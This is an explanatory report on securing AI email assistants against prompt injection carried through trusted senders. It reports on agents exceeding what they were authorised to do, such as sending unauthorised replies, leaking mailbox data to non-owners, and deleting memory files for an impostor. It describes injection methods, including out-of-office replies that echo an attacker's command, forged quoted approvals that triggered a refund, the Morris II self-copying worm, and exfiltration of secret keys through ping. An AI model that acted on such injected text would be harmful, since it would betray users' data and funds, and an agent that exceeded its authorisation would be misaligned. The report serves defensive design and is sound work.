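Suppose Dana's customer has set up its gate well, so the assistant accepts a message only if the customer's own server recorded a DMARC pass and the full address is on the approved-sender list. A message from dana@millbrook.example meets both conditions. An attacker may still have logged in to Dana's mailbox and sent it, or Dana may have sent it herself with a paragraph that an attacker wrote. These cases need different remedies because the first involves a compromised account, while the second involves malicious text sent by the account's real owner.

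### Mail from a hijacked mailbox

A compromised account is a genuine account that an attacker can send from. If the attacker uses Dana's account, the message leaves through Millbrook's servers with Millbrook's signature, so it passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC. The recipient also knows the address.

In January 2026 Microsoft described a campaign against energy companies in which attackers used one such account to take over others. The first phishing email came from the address of an organisation the targets trusted, whose account the attackers had probably taken over beforehand. It linked to SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, and the link led to a sign-in request. The attackers used a technique called adversary-in-the-middle, in which a fake login page passes what the user types to the real one and keeps the session cookie, a token that shows the user has signed in. This can defeat multi-factor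 authentication (MFA), in which a login needs a code or a device as well as a password.

In one mailbox, the attacker created a rule that deleted all incoming mail, then sent more than 600 phishing emails to the owner's contacts inside and outside the company. The attacker chose the recipients from recent email threads. When some of them wrote back to ask whether the message was real, the attacker answered, possibly to reassure them, and deleted the exchange.

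The mail went to recent correspondents, so it would have passed under nearly every definition of a known contact. An assistant also could not have checked whether it was genuine by writing back, because the attacker was reading the replies.

Microsoft reported in October 2025 that, since March, attackers had used 11 hijacked accounts at three universities to send phishing emails to nearly 6,000 accounts at 25 universities. Several of the hijacked accounts had no multifactor authentication. The attackers used fake login links to try to trick employees and redirect their salaries, but they could have sent prompt injections to AI assistants from the same accounts.

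### How often attackers send from real accounts

The best evidence on how often attackers send phishing from hijacked work accounts is from 2018. Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) call this "lateral phishing". In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, they studied 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. All the organisations were customers of Barracuda, where several of the researchers worked. The team picked 69 at random and the other 23 from organisations that had already reported lateral phishing.

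The researchers gathered reports from users and administrators, and trained a classifier to find attacks that nobody had reported. Its inputs were the number of recipients, how unusual that group of recipients was, whether the text contained phrases common in phishing, and how obscure the linked websites were. The researchers checked its alerts by hand. In the four test months, the classifier caught 96 of the 110 known incidents, including 49 that no user had reported, and raised just over 300 false alarms in 87 million emails.

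Altogether they found 1,902 phishing emails from 154 hijacked accounts at 33 organisations. Over seven months, 10 of the 69 randomly chosen organisations (14%) had at least one incident. With so few cases, the true rate among similar organisations could plausibly be from 8% to 25%.

Employees sent about one phishing email for every 60,000 emails, so it is reasonable for a person to trust a colleague's email. But an assistant may search all of a company's mail, and one hostile message can be enough for an attack, so the rate per organisation is more useful here.

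At least 17 of the 154 hijackers (11%) took over another account at the same organisation. Ho and colleagues counted a success only if an employee received a phishing email and later sent a closely related one. They missed any account that was taken over but not used for more phishing, so the real share is probably higher. The median rate was one new account for every 542 colleagues who received the email.

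That last figure may not apply to prompt injection. A phishing email works only if a person clicks the link and types a password, but an assistant may follow hostile text even if no person is fooled.

How much a gate would have helped depends on whom the hijackers wrote to. About 41% of the 101,276 recipients worked at the hijacked account's own organisation, so a gate that accepted all internal mail would have let those messages in. Forty-four hijackers wrote to at least a third of the people the owner had recently emailed, many of whom would have counted the owner as a known contact. But 63 hijackers wrote mostly to people with no close connection to the account, and a gate based on known contacts would have kept out most of that mail.

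The study mainly captured attacks that contained links and went to many people, so it would probably have missed a hijacker who sent one careful email to one accountant. Only 7% of incidents used text tailored to the target, but Ho and colleagues warned that attackers could start using the old emails in a hijacked mailbox to write more convincing ones. Language models have since made that much easier.

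### What the recent figures count

Account theft is clearly still common, but the recent figures do not measure how much mail from known contacts comes from hijackers.

Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) links the phishing service Tycoon2FA to nearly 100,000 compromised organisations since 2023. Microsoft led an operation against the service in March 2026. By June it was sending 92% fewer phishing emails than its earlier average, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026), and no single rival had replaced it at a similar scale.

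Stolen passwords may be losing some importance as a way into companies. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point 2026 industry wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, the first time in 19 years that flaws had overtaken stolen credentials. But Verizon counts breaches of all kinds, so the change does not show that mailboxes have become safer.

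Some of the largest figures count attempted attacks. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* cites a 32% rise in attacks on user identities in the first half of 2025. More than 97% of such attacks were attempts to guess passwords, and MFA blocks most of them. Microsoft (2026) says in its annual Digital Defense Report that it analyses about 31 million signs of identity risk on an average day. These are alerts, not confirmed takeovers.

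IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, recorded $3 billion in losses in 2025 from business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a colleague or supplier to obtain money or data. The FBI's figure for account takeover was $359.7 million, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026).

Business email compromise does not always require a hijacked account. On 1 June 2026, one attacker reached more than 67,000 users in under three hours, using executives' names as display names. Microsoft says the emails came from a Slovak domain and passed SPF and DKIM checks for that domain. A list of allowed senders' full addresses would have blocked them. If the assistant instead treats anyone the user has replied to as a known contact, a similar attacker might soon qualify, because 87% to 92% of first messages in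 these frauds were general openers that invite a reply, such as "Are you at your desk?"

### Limiting the harm from a hijacked account

The sender's organisation has the best chance of noticing a takeover because it can see logins from unusual places, new inbox rules and sudden bulk mailings. Ho and colleagues' classifier needed the organisation's own outgoing mail. Dana's customer sees only the messages Millbrook sends it, and hijackers often hide the other recipients by blind-copying everyone.

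The time a message was sent is little help in spotting a hijacked account. Of the 180 incidents in the study, 15 came from accounts that had sent nothing in the previous 30 days, and another 18 fell outside the hours when the owner had been writing. The timing of the rest looked normal. Removing silent contacts from the approved-sender list would therefore catch only a minority of hijackers. Long silence may be a somewhat better warning at universities, where attackers often target the dormant accounts of former students and retired staff, according to SecurityBrief. Many of those accounts are older than the university's current MFA rules.

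A gate is more useful once somebody has noticed the takeover. In one of the university attacks, about 10% of 500 recipients reported the email as suspicious. If Millbrook warns its customer, an administrator can take Dana's address off the list and hide from the assistant everything the address has sent since the takeover. The address should stay off the list until Dana has changed her password and Millbrook has ended the attacker's open sessions and removed any inbox rules and MFA devices the attacker added. Microsoft warns that a new password alone is not enough after an adversary-in-the-middle attack.

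Microsoft can delete phishing emails from its customers' mailboxes after delivery. An assistant's search index and memory (the notes that some assistants keep between tasks) need the same clean-up. In a summary of the Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2026) says email was the main route its red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, observed for planting text in an agent's memory. A note saved from a hijacked mailbox could affect the assistant long after Dana recovers the account. The software should record which message each note came from, so that it can delete both.

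None of this helps until somebody notices the attack. The customer should confirm any change of bank details with Dana by some means other than email, such as calling a phone number already on file. A number given in the email isn't reliable, because the attacker may have put it there.

### Assistants that send the attack on

An attacker may not need Dana's password if Dana's assistant will send the hostile text. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) demonstrated this early on with a mock email. The assistant read the email, asked for the user's contacts and prepared a copy of the email's instructions for each contact.

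In 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built a fuller version called Morris II, named after a 1988 worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet. Morris II is text that spreads when a model repeats it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes its three parts as wording meant to make the model obey, an instruction to repeat the whole text in the model's output, and a harmful task.

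The assistant stored the email when it arrived. Later, while writing a new message, it retrieved the email, copied the email's instructions into the message and added private details from the mailbox. If the recipient's assistant stored that message, the cycle could repeat. The attack required no clicks, but it worked only if the assistants stored, retrieved and processed the email automatically.

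The researchers tested this in a closed system with 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose internal mail became public after it collapsed. In one configuration, a compromised assistant compromised another with about one in five of the messages it wrote. If that rate held outside the test, an assistant that wrote to ten users of similar assistants would compromise about two more, so the attack would grow. If only one recipient in ten used such an assistant, each compromised assistant would have to write more than 50 messages to keep the attack growing.

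A sender gate might stop the first hostile email if it came from a stranger. It would do much less to stop the later ones that the assistant sends, because each comes from the owner's real address with a valid signature, and often goes to people who know the owner. Nobody has stolen the account, but the owner is now a trusted sender of text that they did not write and may not have read.

*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reports that the attack still worked on Falcon3, an open model from December 2024. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes a partial version against a real product, Google's Gemini assistant. Text in an email's subject line got Gemini to open a web address that contained the topic of another email.

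The same work outlines how an attacker could turn this into a worm by collecting the victim's contacts and emailing them the same text. A gate would treat those emails as a stranger's if the attacker's own server sent them, but they would come from a known contact if the victim's assistant sent them.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) lists two AI worms that followed Morris II: Prompt Infection, which targets groups of cooperating agents, and AgentHopper, which targets coding assistants. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm directed by AI agents, but it spreads by breaking into networked machines, not through messages. Morris II showed that an AI email worm is feasible, though it never spread on public email systems.

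To break the cycle, software could compare each outgoing draft with the emails the assistant retrieved, and hold the draft for the user to review if it repeats a long passage outside an ordinary quotation.

### Forwarded text and attachments

Now suppose Dana's account is safe and no assistant is involved. A stranger sends Millbrook an enquiry, and Dana forwards it to the customer with the line "Can you help with this?" Millbrook's server signs Dana's line and the stranger's paragraphs together. The customer's server can confirm that nobody has changed the text since it was signed, but DKIM does not record who wrote which part.

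Quoted replies and attachments can also contain text that the verified sender didn't write. A mailing-list digest, which combines several posts in one email, can include text from a dozen authors under a single DMARC pass.

Dana may not see all the text she forwards. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe emails that contain a formatted version and a plain-text version with different content. The person reads the formatted version, while the agent may read the plain-text one. Developers can reduce this problem by giving the model only the text the mail program would display, though identifying that text for every message is harder than it sounds.

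In June 2026, Microsoft observed a phishing campaign that sent emails to more than 107,000 users at nearly 19,000 organisations. The emails appeared to come from a department of the recipient's own organisation, although DKIM had passed for an unrelated domain. Each email had a second complete email attached, disguised as a Microsoft Teams recording. An assistant that opened the attachment would find another From line, which the checks on the outer message do not cover.

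Each of these emails also had a calendar invitation attached. Malicious calendar files nearly quadrupled in June, although they were a small share of malicious attachments. Microsoft notes that such files can put links into a user's calendar without the user opening anything. If an assistant also reads the calendar, the gate has to check who sent each event.

### Automatic replies that return a stranger's words

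When someone is away, their mail server may reply to each message automatically and repeat its subject line. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire show how this can put an attacker's words into a message that the victim's domain has signed. The attacker emails the victim, forging a company's support address as the sender and putting a command in the subject line. The victim's server sends its out-of-office reply to the real support address. The company's AI agent then receives an authentic email from the victim with the attacker's command, such as a request for payment, in the subject line.

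The victim does nothing wrong and may not learn of the attack until they return. The attack works because the victim's server answers a message without verifying who sent it, and because the agent treats every word in an authenticated email as the customer's own.

A mail server can avoid the first fault by not sending automatic replies to messages that fail DMARC. The company can deal with the second in its own software. An agent should not take instructions from a message that has the Auto-Submitted header, the standard way to mark automatic email. Some servers may leave the header out, so the software should also check whether the company sent the message that the reply refers to. In this attack, it did not. Requiring the customer to sign in before any payment would stop the attack even if both checks failed.

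### Quoted text that looks like an approval

Support software often displays each quoted reply in a long email thread as a separate message. Mail programs usually mark quoted lines with ">", which anyone can type. In another case from Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, an attacker wrote an email that included a fake earlier reply from the company's support team. The software displayed the fake reply as a message from an approved staff member. The AI agent took it for an internal approval and went ahead with a $4,200 refund.

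The outer email could have passed every authentication check, because the attacker did not need to forge its sender. The software wrongly relied on the quoted passage itself to identify who had written it. It should build the conversation from the messages the company sent and received, and show anything else as text quoted by the latest sender. Refund approval should be a separate record that a signed-in employee creates in the company's own system.

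Sorting messages into threads can cause a related fault. Some support systems give each case its own email address containing a predictable number. An outsider who guesses the number can add a message to another customer's case, where the agent may read it together with that customer's private details. To prevent this, the software should compare each new sender with the people already on the case. Random case addresses would also help.

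### Notices from genuine services

Many online services send notices that contain text from their users, such as the title of a shared document or a note on a payment request. The service signs the entire email with its own domain, including the user's text, as Google did with the replayed alerts of April 2025.

A warning from the University of British Columbia, UBC (2025), includes a more ordinary example, a phishing email whose subject line said a named person had "shared" a document called "Employee Salary Adjustment Approval1". File-sharing notices usually use this wording, and in a genuine notice the person who shares the document chooses its title. An assistant that trusts the file-sharing service may trust that title as much as the service's own words.

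The service records which words came from a user, but its notices may not mark them in a way that software can rely on. A developer could write code to separate the user's words from the fixed wording, but the code might fail whenever the service redesigned its emails. It is more reliable to treat the notice only as a sign that something has happened. The assistant's software can then request the details directly from the service and receive the title and the sharer's account as separate items. The gate can check the sharer like any other sender.

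Whoever shares a document or calendar invitation needs to be checked, even if the assistant never reads the sharing notification. *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes GeminiJack, a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise in which just sharing either one with someone could cause the assistant to leak company data.

### Earlier messages in a Teams thread

Some software checks the sender of a new message but not the senders of the older messages it fetches for context. OpenClaw, the AI agent with the flawed approved-sender lists, had this fault in its Microsoft Teams connection. When someone wrote to the agent in a thread, the software could fetch the thread's history through Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to read data from Microsoft's services. Wiz's *CVE-2026-41365* explains that OpenClaw did not apply the sender list to those older messages. A question from a listed person could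 therefore bring in text from people who were not on the list.

The fault affected versions up to 2026.3.28, according to OSV's *GHSA-chfm-xgc4-47rj* (2026). The developers fixed it in version 2026.3.31 by filtering the history as well.

Security databases rate the vulnerability's severity differently, with 2.3 out of 10 in OSV and 5.3 in VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.31*. OSV's score is based on an attack that needs particular conditions and some involvement by a user, and it includes only the attacker's influence on the system. VulnCheck's is based on an attacker who has an ordinary account but needs no help from anyone, and it also includes the exposure of messages. The lower score seems fair for an agent with few tools. If the agent can send files or run commands, the harm depends on the instructions in the unlisted text, which neither score can take into account.

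VulnCheck classifies the flaw as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Here, the agent had permission to read the whole thread, and the listed user had permission to instruct the agent. Neither permission allowed everyone else in the thread to instruct it.

Email assistants can easily repeat this mistake. If the customer's assistant receives a message from Dana and loads the rest of the thread for context, it should check the sender and authentication result of every earlier message before giving any of them to the model.

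### What checking each passage would take

Authentication applies to a whole message, but an assistant has to determine whether to trust each passage in it. The software would first have to divide the message into parts that may have different authors, then look for evidence of who wrote each part. That evidence has to come from outside the passage, since an attacker can type any name, date or quotation mark.

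Suppose Dana's next email contains the parts below. Dana received a delivery notice from a courier company and passes it on in one of two ways.

| Part of Dana's email | Evidence the software could use | What a match would show |
|---|---|---|
| New sentences at the top | A DMARC pass and Dana's address on the list | Millbrook's domain authorised the email that contains them |
| Quotation from the customer's earlier email | The same words in the customer's sent mail | The customer really sent those words |
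| Courier's notice, pasted as text | A copy from the courier in the customer's own mailbox, if one exists | The courier's domain sent the same text to the customer |
| Courier's notice, attached as a complete email | A valid DKIM signature from the courier's domain | The courier's domain signed the notice, perhaps for somebody else |
| Price list as a PDF | A digital signature inside the file | The holder of the signing key signed the file |

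The software should label a part as untrusted if it finds no such evidence. Forwarded text would usually get this label, because ordinary forwarding copies the words into a new message without the original signature. Forwarding the email as an attachment can preserve the signature, but the check still fails if the courier has since withdrawn the public key. The proposed DKIM2 standard could show what a mailing list added, but not who wrote a paragraph that Dana pasted in before Millbrook signed the email.

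The labels also have to apply to anything the assistant writes based on an email. If it summarises Dana's email and saves the summary, the summary may contain the stranger's instructions in new words. An integrity label marks data as "trusted" or "untrusted", and software carries the label over to anything derived from that data. A summary of both trusted and untrusted passages would be labelled untrusted.

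A simpler rule gives the whole message the label of its least trusted part. This avoids the risk of dividing the text in the wrong place, but many work emails contain a long quoted thread or an attachment, so the assistant would distrust much of its user's ordinary mail. A reading gate could instead remove only the parts it cannot verify. If Dana writes "Yes, go ahead" above a quoted question, the software can replace the quotation with the customer's stored copy of the question, so the model still has the context.

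Even careful division can miss text that Dana copies from a stranger's email and pastes unmarked among her own sentences, because the software would treat it all as one passage from a listed sender. None of these checks would expose a hijacker who typed new sentences in Dana's mailbox either, because the hijacker's messages would pass DMARC and come from her listed address.

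## Telling the model who sent a message

A developer could let the model judge each email from evidence about its sender, instead of dividing Dana's email with code. The assistant's software would add a few lines above each email, such as the sender's full address, the DMARC result and the word "external". The developer's standing instructions would tell the model to be wary of outside or unauthenticated mail.

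With this approach the assistant still reads every message, so the customer loses no enquiries from new buyers. The model can also take into account things that a fixed rule ignores. For example, it might accept a delivery date from a stranger but flag new bank details from Dana. The approach also takes little work to set up, since it only adds a few lines of text.

However, no software enforces the model's judgement, and the agent that Varonis tested failed even though it had instructions to verify senders.

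### A label is more text

Software that fetches email usually passes it to the model as named fields, such as sender, subject and body. The mail system supplies the sender field, but in a malicious email the attacker writes the subject and body. An ordinary program can determine exactly where each field ends, but a model has to infer it from the characters it receives.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that this inference can fail. Text in the body of one email could make a model treat part of that email as a second one from somebody else. In tests of six models on data in JSON, a common format for such fields, attacks of this type succeeded between 31.3% and 43.3% of the time. Three coding agents similarly mistook an attacker's comment on a software project for one by the project's maintainer.

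Most existing defences try to stop a model from following instructions it finds in outside material. They do much less against false information about who sent a message, because it is not an instruction. Against the best defences Choi and colleagues tested, injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, but false data succeeded up to 50% of the time.

Developers could try to solve this with special markers that an attacker cannot type, like those chat models already use to separate the developer's instructions, the user's requests and the output of tools. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) studies how much these markers affect a model internally. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise each marker's effect on the model's internal activity. They then applied the classifier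 to text whose style did not match its marker. In one test, when passages written like a model's own reasoning carried the marker for user text, the classifier still gave them an average 85% probability of being reasoning and only 2% of being user text.

This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the least confusion to 70% in the group with the most. Ye and colleagues did not test sender labels, but a label in plain words seems unlikely to work better than a dedicated marker.

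An attacker can also explain away a correct label. An email marked "external" might say that Dana is using a personal account because Millbrook's mail server is down. The model then has to determine whether Dana really sent it.

A label can also disappear as an assistant works. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that summaries, and especially memory notes, often kept a claim but dropped the warning that nobody had verified it.

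### How much a label changes

The most direct test would give a model the same email twice and change only the authentication result, but nobody appears to have published one. The closest is in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which changed only a label for the source of a piece of information.

In each of their 450 tasks, a model had to choose its next action, including details such as the recipient of an email. The researchers added a claim that pointed to a wrong choice and labeled it as coming from either a trusted current record or an untrusted external source. They kept the claim's wording and position the same in both versions.

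| What the model received | Average error rate, five models |
|---|---|
| No misleading claim | 6.7% |
| Misleading claim with an "untrusted" label | 9.5% |
| Misleading claim with a "trusted" label | 12.2% |

The claim caused about half as many errors when it was labeled "untrusted" as when it was labeled "trusted." The models therefore used the label, but the untrusted claim still influenced some of their actions.

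These models also had an explicit policy on which sources could determine an action. Without it, the error rate for untrusted claims rose from 9.5% to 14.9%. The benefit varied a lot between models. The policy cut a Mistral model's error rate from 20.8% to 2.7% but did not help a DeepSeek model. A developer would have to test a sender label on the particular model, and again when the model changes.

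All five models were open-weight, and the claims were not written to defeat the label. An attacker would word them more carefully, so these error rates are weak evidence of how often a real attack would succeed.

The table also shows that the misleading claim did more harm when it was labeled "trusted". If the customer's software marks Dana's mail "verified", anyone who hijacks Dana's mailbox benefits from that label too.

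Some questions about a sender have exact answers and do not need a model's judgement. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) includes ten test cases in which an impostor sends a fake invoice or offer from acme-suppliers.com, while the real vendor uses acme-supplies.com. The agent has to check the exact address, not the display name, and ordinary code can do this without error, as it can with mil1brook.example.

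### ClawSafety and the trusted colleague

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) measured what agents do when a harmful email seems to come from a trusted colleague. The benchmark has 120 test cases in software engineering, finance, healthcare, law and the running of computer systems. In each case, the attacker could put hostile text in an email, a web page or a skill file, which is a set of working instructions that an agent loads and normally follows.

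The agent worked in a mock workspace of 50 to 60 files and talked with its user for up to 64 turns. It encountered the hostile text around turn 46, after doing normal work. The harmful emails were in an inbox among ordinary messages. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the whole harmful action, such as overwriting a trusted file or putting secret values into a report.

The researchers tested five models on OpenClaw and ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on two other agent programs, Nanobot and NemoClaw. They ran each case three times and recorded the majority outcome, for a total of 2,520 runs.

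| Model | Agent program | Email | Web pages | Skill files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw | 45.0% | 20.0% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenClaw | 55.0% | 37.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | OpenClaw | 60.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | OpenClaw | 67.5% | 52.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenClaw | 75.0% | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | NemoClaw | 58.3% | 20.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nanobot | 62.5% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
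| Average of all seven | | 60.5% | 38.4% | 69.4% |

Email was more dangerous than web pages in every row of the table. Wei and colleagues attribute this to trust, since an email comes from a colleague and a web page from outside. That is plausible, but the emails and web pages contained different attacks, which may explain part of the gap.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with email on the two other programs than on OpenClaw. Each combination had at most 40 email cases, so the difference could be chance, but it suggests that a result for one model may not carry over to another product that uses it.

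On OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or carried out a destructive action, regardless of how the attack arrived, while GPT-5.1 did so in 60% to 63% of such cases. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 did put sensitive data into documents in 65% of the cases designed to make it do so.

### Which senders the agents trusted

In a smaller ClawSafety experiment, the sender's identity affected the result, but to the attacker's advantage. The researchers planted five secret values in each of eight cases. When the workspace referred to colleagues by names that matched the senders of the harmful emails, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked all 40 values. When the researchers replaced the names with job titles such as "the incident commander", it leaked 19.

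Wei and colleagues conclude that the agent trusted the email less because it could no longer match the sender to a known colleague. If they are right, a model that takes the sender into account may be safer against strangers but easier for anyone who controls a familiar account to fool.

A plausible role seemed to matter more than rank. In a finance case, the treasurer was responsible for the payment being settled. An email in the treasurer's name asked for data as a routine check, and the agent disclosed it. An email in the name of the chief financial officer, who ranks higher, failed. Emails from junior staff and automated accounts did even worse. The chief financial officer's email also made a broader request, so the sender was not the only difference. Still, the result is a reason to doubt an approved-sender list that protects only the names of senior executives, since an attacker may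 gain more by impersonating Dana, who sends invoices every month, than Millbrook's chief executive.

The researchers also report that agents "categorically" rejected emails from unknown addresses, however the emails were worded. This is only weak support for leaving the decision to the model, because they observed it while designing the cases. The benchmark has no set of emails from strangers and gives no rejection rate. The design process also discarded attacks that failed, so nobody knows whether a determined stranger would have succeeded.

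ClawSafety describes the harmful emails as coming from a "spoofed trusted sender", but does not mention any SPF, DKIM or DMARC results in the model's input. So it cannot show whether a DMARC failure would have made the models more careful.

Newer models have replaced all five and may do better. The figures are more useful as a warning about trusted senders than as an estimate of how often today's assistants would fail.

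### Agents that confused owners with others

A model also has to work out whose instructions it should follow. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers tried to break a group of OpenClaw agents running on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, an email account and access to Discord, where people other than its owner could also talk to it.

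The agents did most of what people other than their owners asked if it did not look harmful. One of these people, a researcher, complained to an agent about a lost email and said that time was running out. The agent gave the researcher a list of 124 emails with their senders and subjects, and later the text of nine emails unrelated to the researcher. Another agent refused a request for a Social Security number contained in an email, but disclosed the number when the same person asked for the whole email.

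In one test, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of the agent's owner. The agent refused the impostor's requests in the channel where they had already been talking, because the account's permanent ID had not changed. When the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name, the agent accepted the name and followed instructions to delete its memory files and hand over administrative access.

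Shapira and colleagues suggest including the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, so it is available in every channel. That would probably help, but the agent had already used the ID correctly once and then failed to use it in a new conversation. Code that compares the ID before the model sees a message would produce the same result both times.

The agents did resist some impersonation. One refused more than 14 variations of a request that used fake tags claiming administrator authority. Two others rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They relied on a reply from the owner's Discord account, which was one of the accounts the email said had been taken over. They were right to reject the email, but their check would have failed in a real takeover because the hijacker could have sent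 the same reply.

According to Shapira and colleagues, these agents had no reliable way to represent whom they served and what they owed to everyone else. They tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or coercive. The researchers looked for examples of failure and did not measure how often they occur, so the cases show only that such confusion can happen in a working system.

### When the right sender makes the wrong request

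Even a model that always identified the sender correctly could do the wrong thing. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) bases this argument on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that sharing information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what conditions it may be shared. The paper applies the same five factors to an agent's actions, treating the person who made the request as the sender.

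Suppose Dana asks the customer's assistant for a copy of Millbrook's latest purchase order. This is a normal request from a supplier. Even coming from Dana, it would be inappropriate if the copy were going to an unfamiliar address, if the order belonged to a competitor of Millbrook, or if she asked for payroll records instead. It would also be inappropriate if the user had told the assistant only to summarise the morning's mail.

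Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a similar situation with 100 email threads and no attacker. In each thread, a colleague forwarded a message from an outside contact and made two requests. The user had authorised the first, such as creating a ticket in an internal system, but not the second, which required a reply to the outside contact. GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorised reply in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. A label identifying the colleague would not have distinguished the two requests, since the colleague made both.

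In a further experiment, the assistant had the user's permission to handle certain requests, then received one outside that permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried it out in 29.9% of cases when it had seen no earlier exchanges, but in 7.0% after seeing examples of permitted requests. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 improved less, and both still carried out the request in about 24% of cases. A record of past dealings with Dana might be more useful to a model than the word "verified", because it shows what Dana normally asks for. However, a hijacker could imitate those requests.

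Attackers can also supply false answers to the five questions. The researchers had one model write emails to an assistant that was not authorised to reply, revising them after each failure. These emails succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common successful approach was to make up an earlier message from the user, which the assistant treated as the user's permission. The attacker had up to three series of 15 attempts, with feedback after each attempt, which is more help than most real attackers would get, but 61.4% of first attempts worked.

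### Why no policy can be right every time

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that better judgement cannot remove the problem completely. An assistant may have exactly the same information whether the department head approved a refund or an attacker invented the approval. If it cannot check, it must act with the same probability, *p*, in both cases.

It then carries out the attack with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so a more cautious assistant carries out fewer attacks only by refusing more genuine requests.

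The proof is sound but covers fewer cases than the paper's title suggests. It applies only when the two situations look identical to the assistant, which the researchers acknowledge depends on what the assistant can verify. They expect such cases to become more common as agents act with less supervision. They also list ways to tell the situations apart, including verifying the sender's identity cryptographically, checking outside records and asking the user.

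Sender authentication is one such check. It usually shows whether a message came from Dana or a forger, but not whether Dana's request is reasonable or one the user would refuse.

Sorting mail by source therefore answers only one of the five questions. An assistant that relies on it will trust a colleague who asks for too much and turn away a stranger with a proper request, such as a customer who wants a copy of an invoice. This may still be reasonable if strangers' requests are rarely urgent and the assistant has access to valuable data. But permission to act has to come from the user, through a channel that someone sending an email cannot imitate.

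Clear limits from the user help. In the test with two requests in one thread, the researchers added a statement that any outside communication needed the user's approval. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then sent no unapproved replies, but GPT-5.2 still sent them in 12% of the threads. A company that could not accept that rate would need software to block unapproved replies.

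## Letting the assistant read everything but limiting what it may do

Software can block an unapproved reply because the model only requests actions and ordinary code carries them out. An action gate checks each request against a rule before the code acts on it. Even if a stranger's email has completely fooled the model, the gate blocks any action the rule forbids.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and other institutions, recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Code outside the model, called a reference monitor, checks every request the model makes against a written policy. An email can't change this policy, even if it changes what the model requests.

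The monitor also needs a record of who wrote the text the model has read. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian showed that an assistant must sometimes err if a genuine request and an attack look identical to it. In *Conflux*, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) apply similar reasoning to any fixed rule that looks only at the text, and point out that a record of authorship can distinguish the two cases. The model must still choose between permitted actions, because the user may want only one of them.

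The monitor also has to check every action that can send data out. At one time, Claude Code required approval for many commands that could contact an outside server, but not for "ping", which tests a connection. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and ping an address containing them, and looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker. The monitor for an inbox assistant therefore has to treat looking up a server's address as sending data, like the image request in EchoLeak.

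### How one stranger's message restricts a session

Software must determine whether a stranger's text influenced a request before it can apply an action gate. It can do this with integrity labels, which mark anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data as untrusted.

If the assistant summarises nine emails from colleagues and one from a stranger, the summary is untrusted even if the stranger's email added nothing to it. Nobody can yet reliably trace which parts of a model's input shaped its output, so the safe assumption is that every part did.

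The idea comes from a security model Biba published in the 1970s, in which a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's level of trust. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to AI agents. Once an agent has read untrusted data, it may no longer authorise actions that require a higher level of trust.

This rule quickly becomes restrictive. Suppose 30% of the messages in a mailbox come from untrusted senders, and each message's sender is independent of the others. The chance that all *n* messages in a batch come from trusted senders is 0.7 to the power *n*, which is about 2.8% for ten messages. The table compares this mailbox with one in which only 5% of messages are untrusted.

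| Messages read | Chance that all are trusted, 30% untrusted | Chance that all are trusted, 5% untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% |
| 3 | 34% | 86% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 60% |
| 50 | Practically zero | 7.7% |

Real messages are not independent. A search for the Millbrook contract may do better than these figures because it will mostly return mail from Millbrook and the user's colleagues, while a summary of the morning's new enquiries will do worse.

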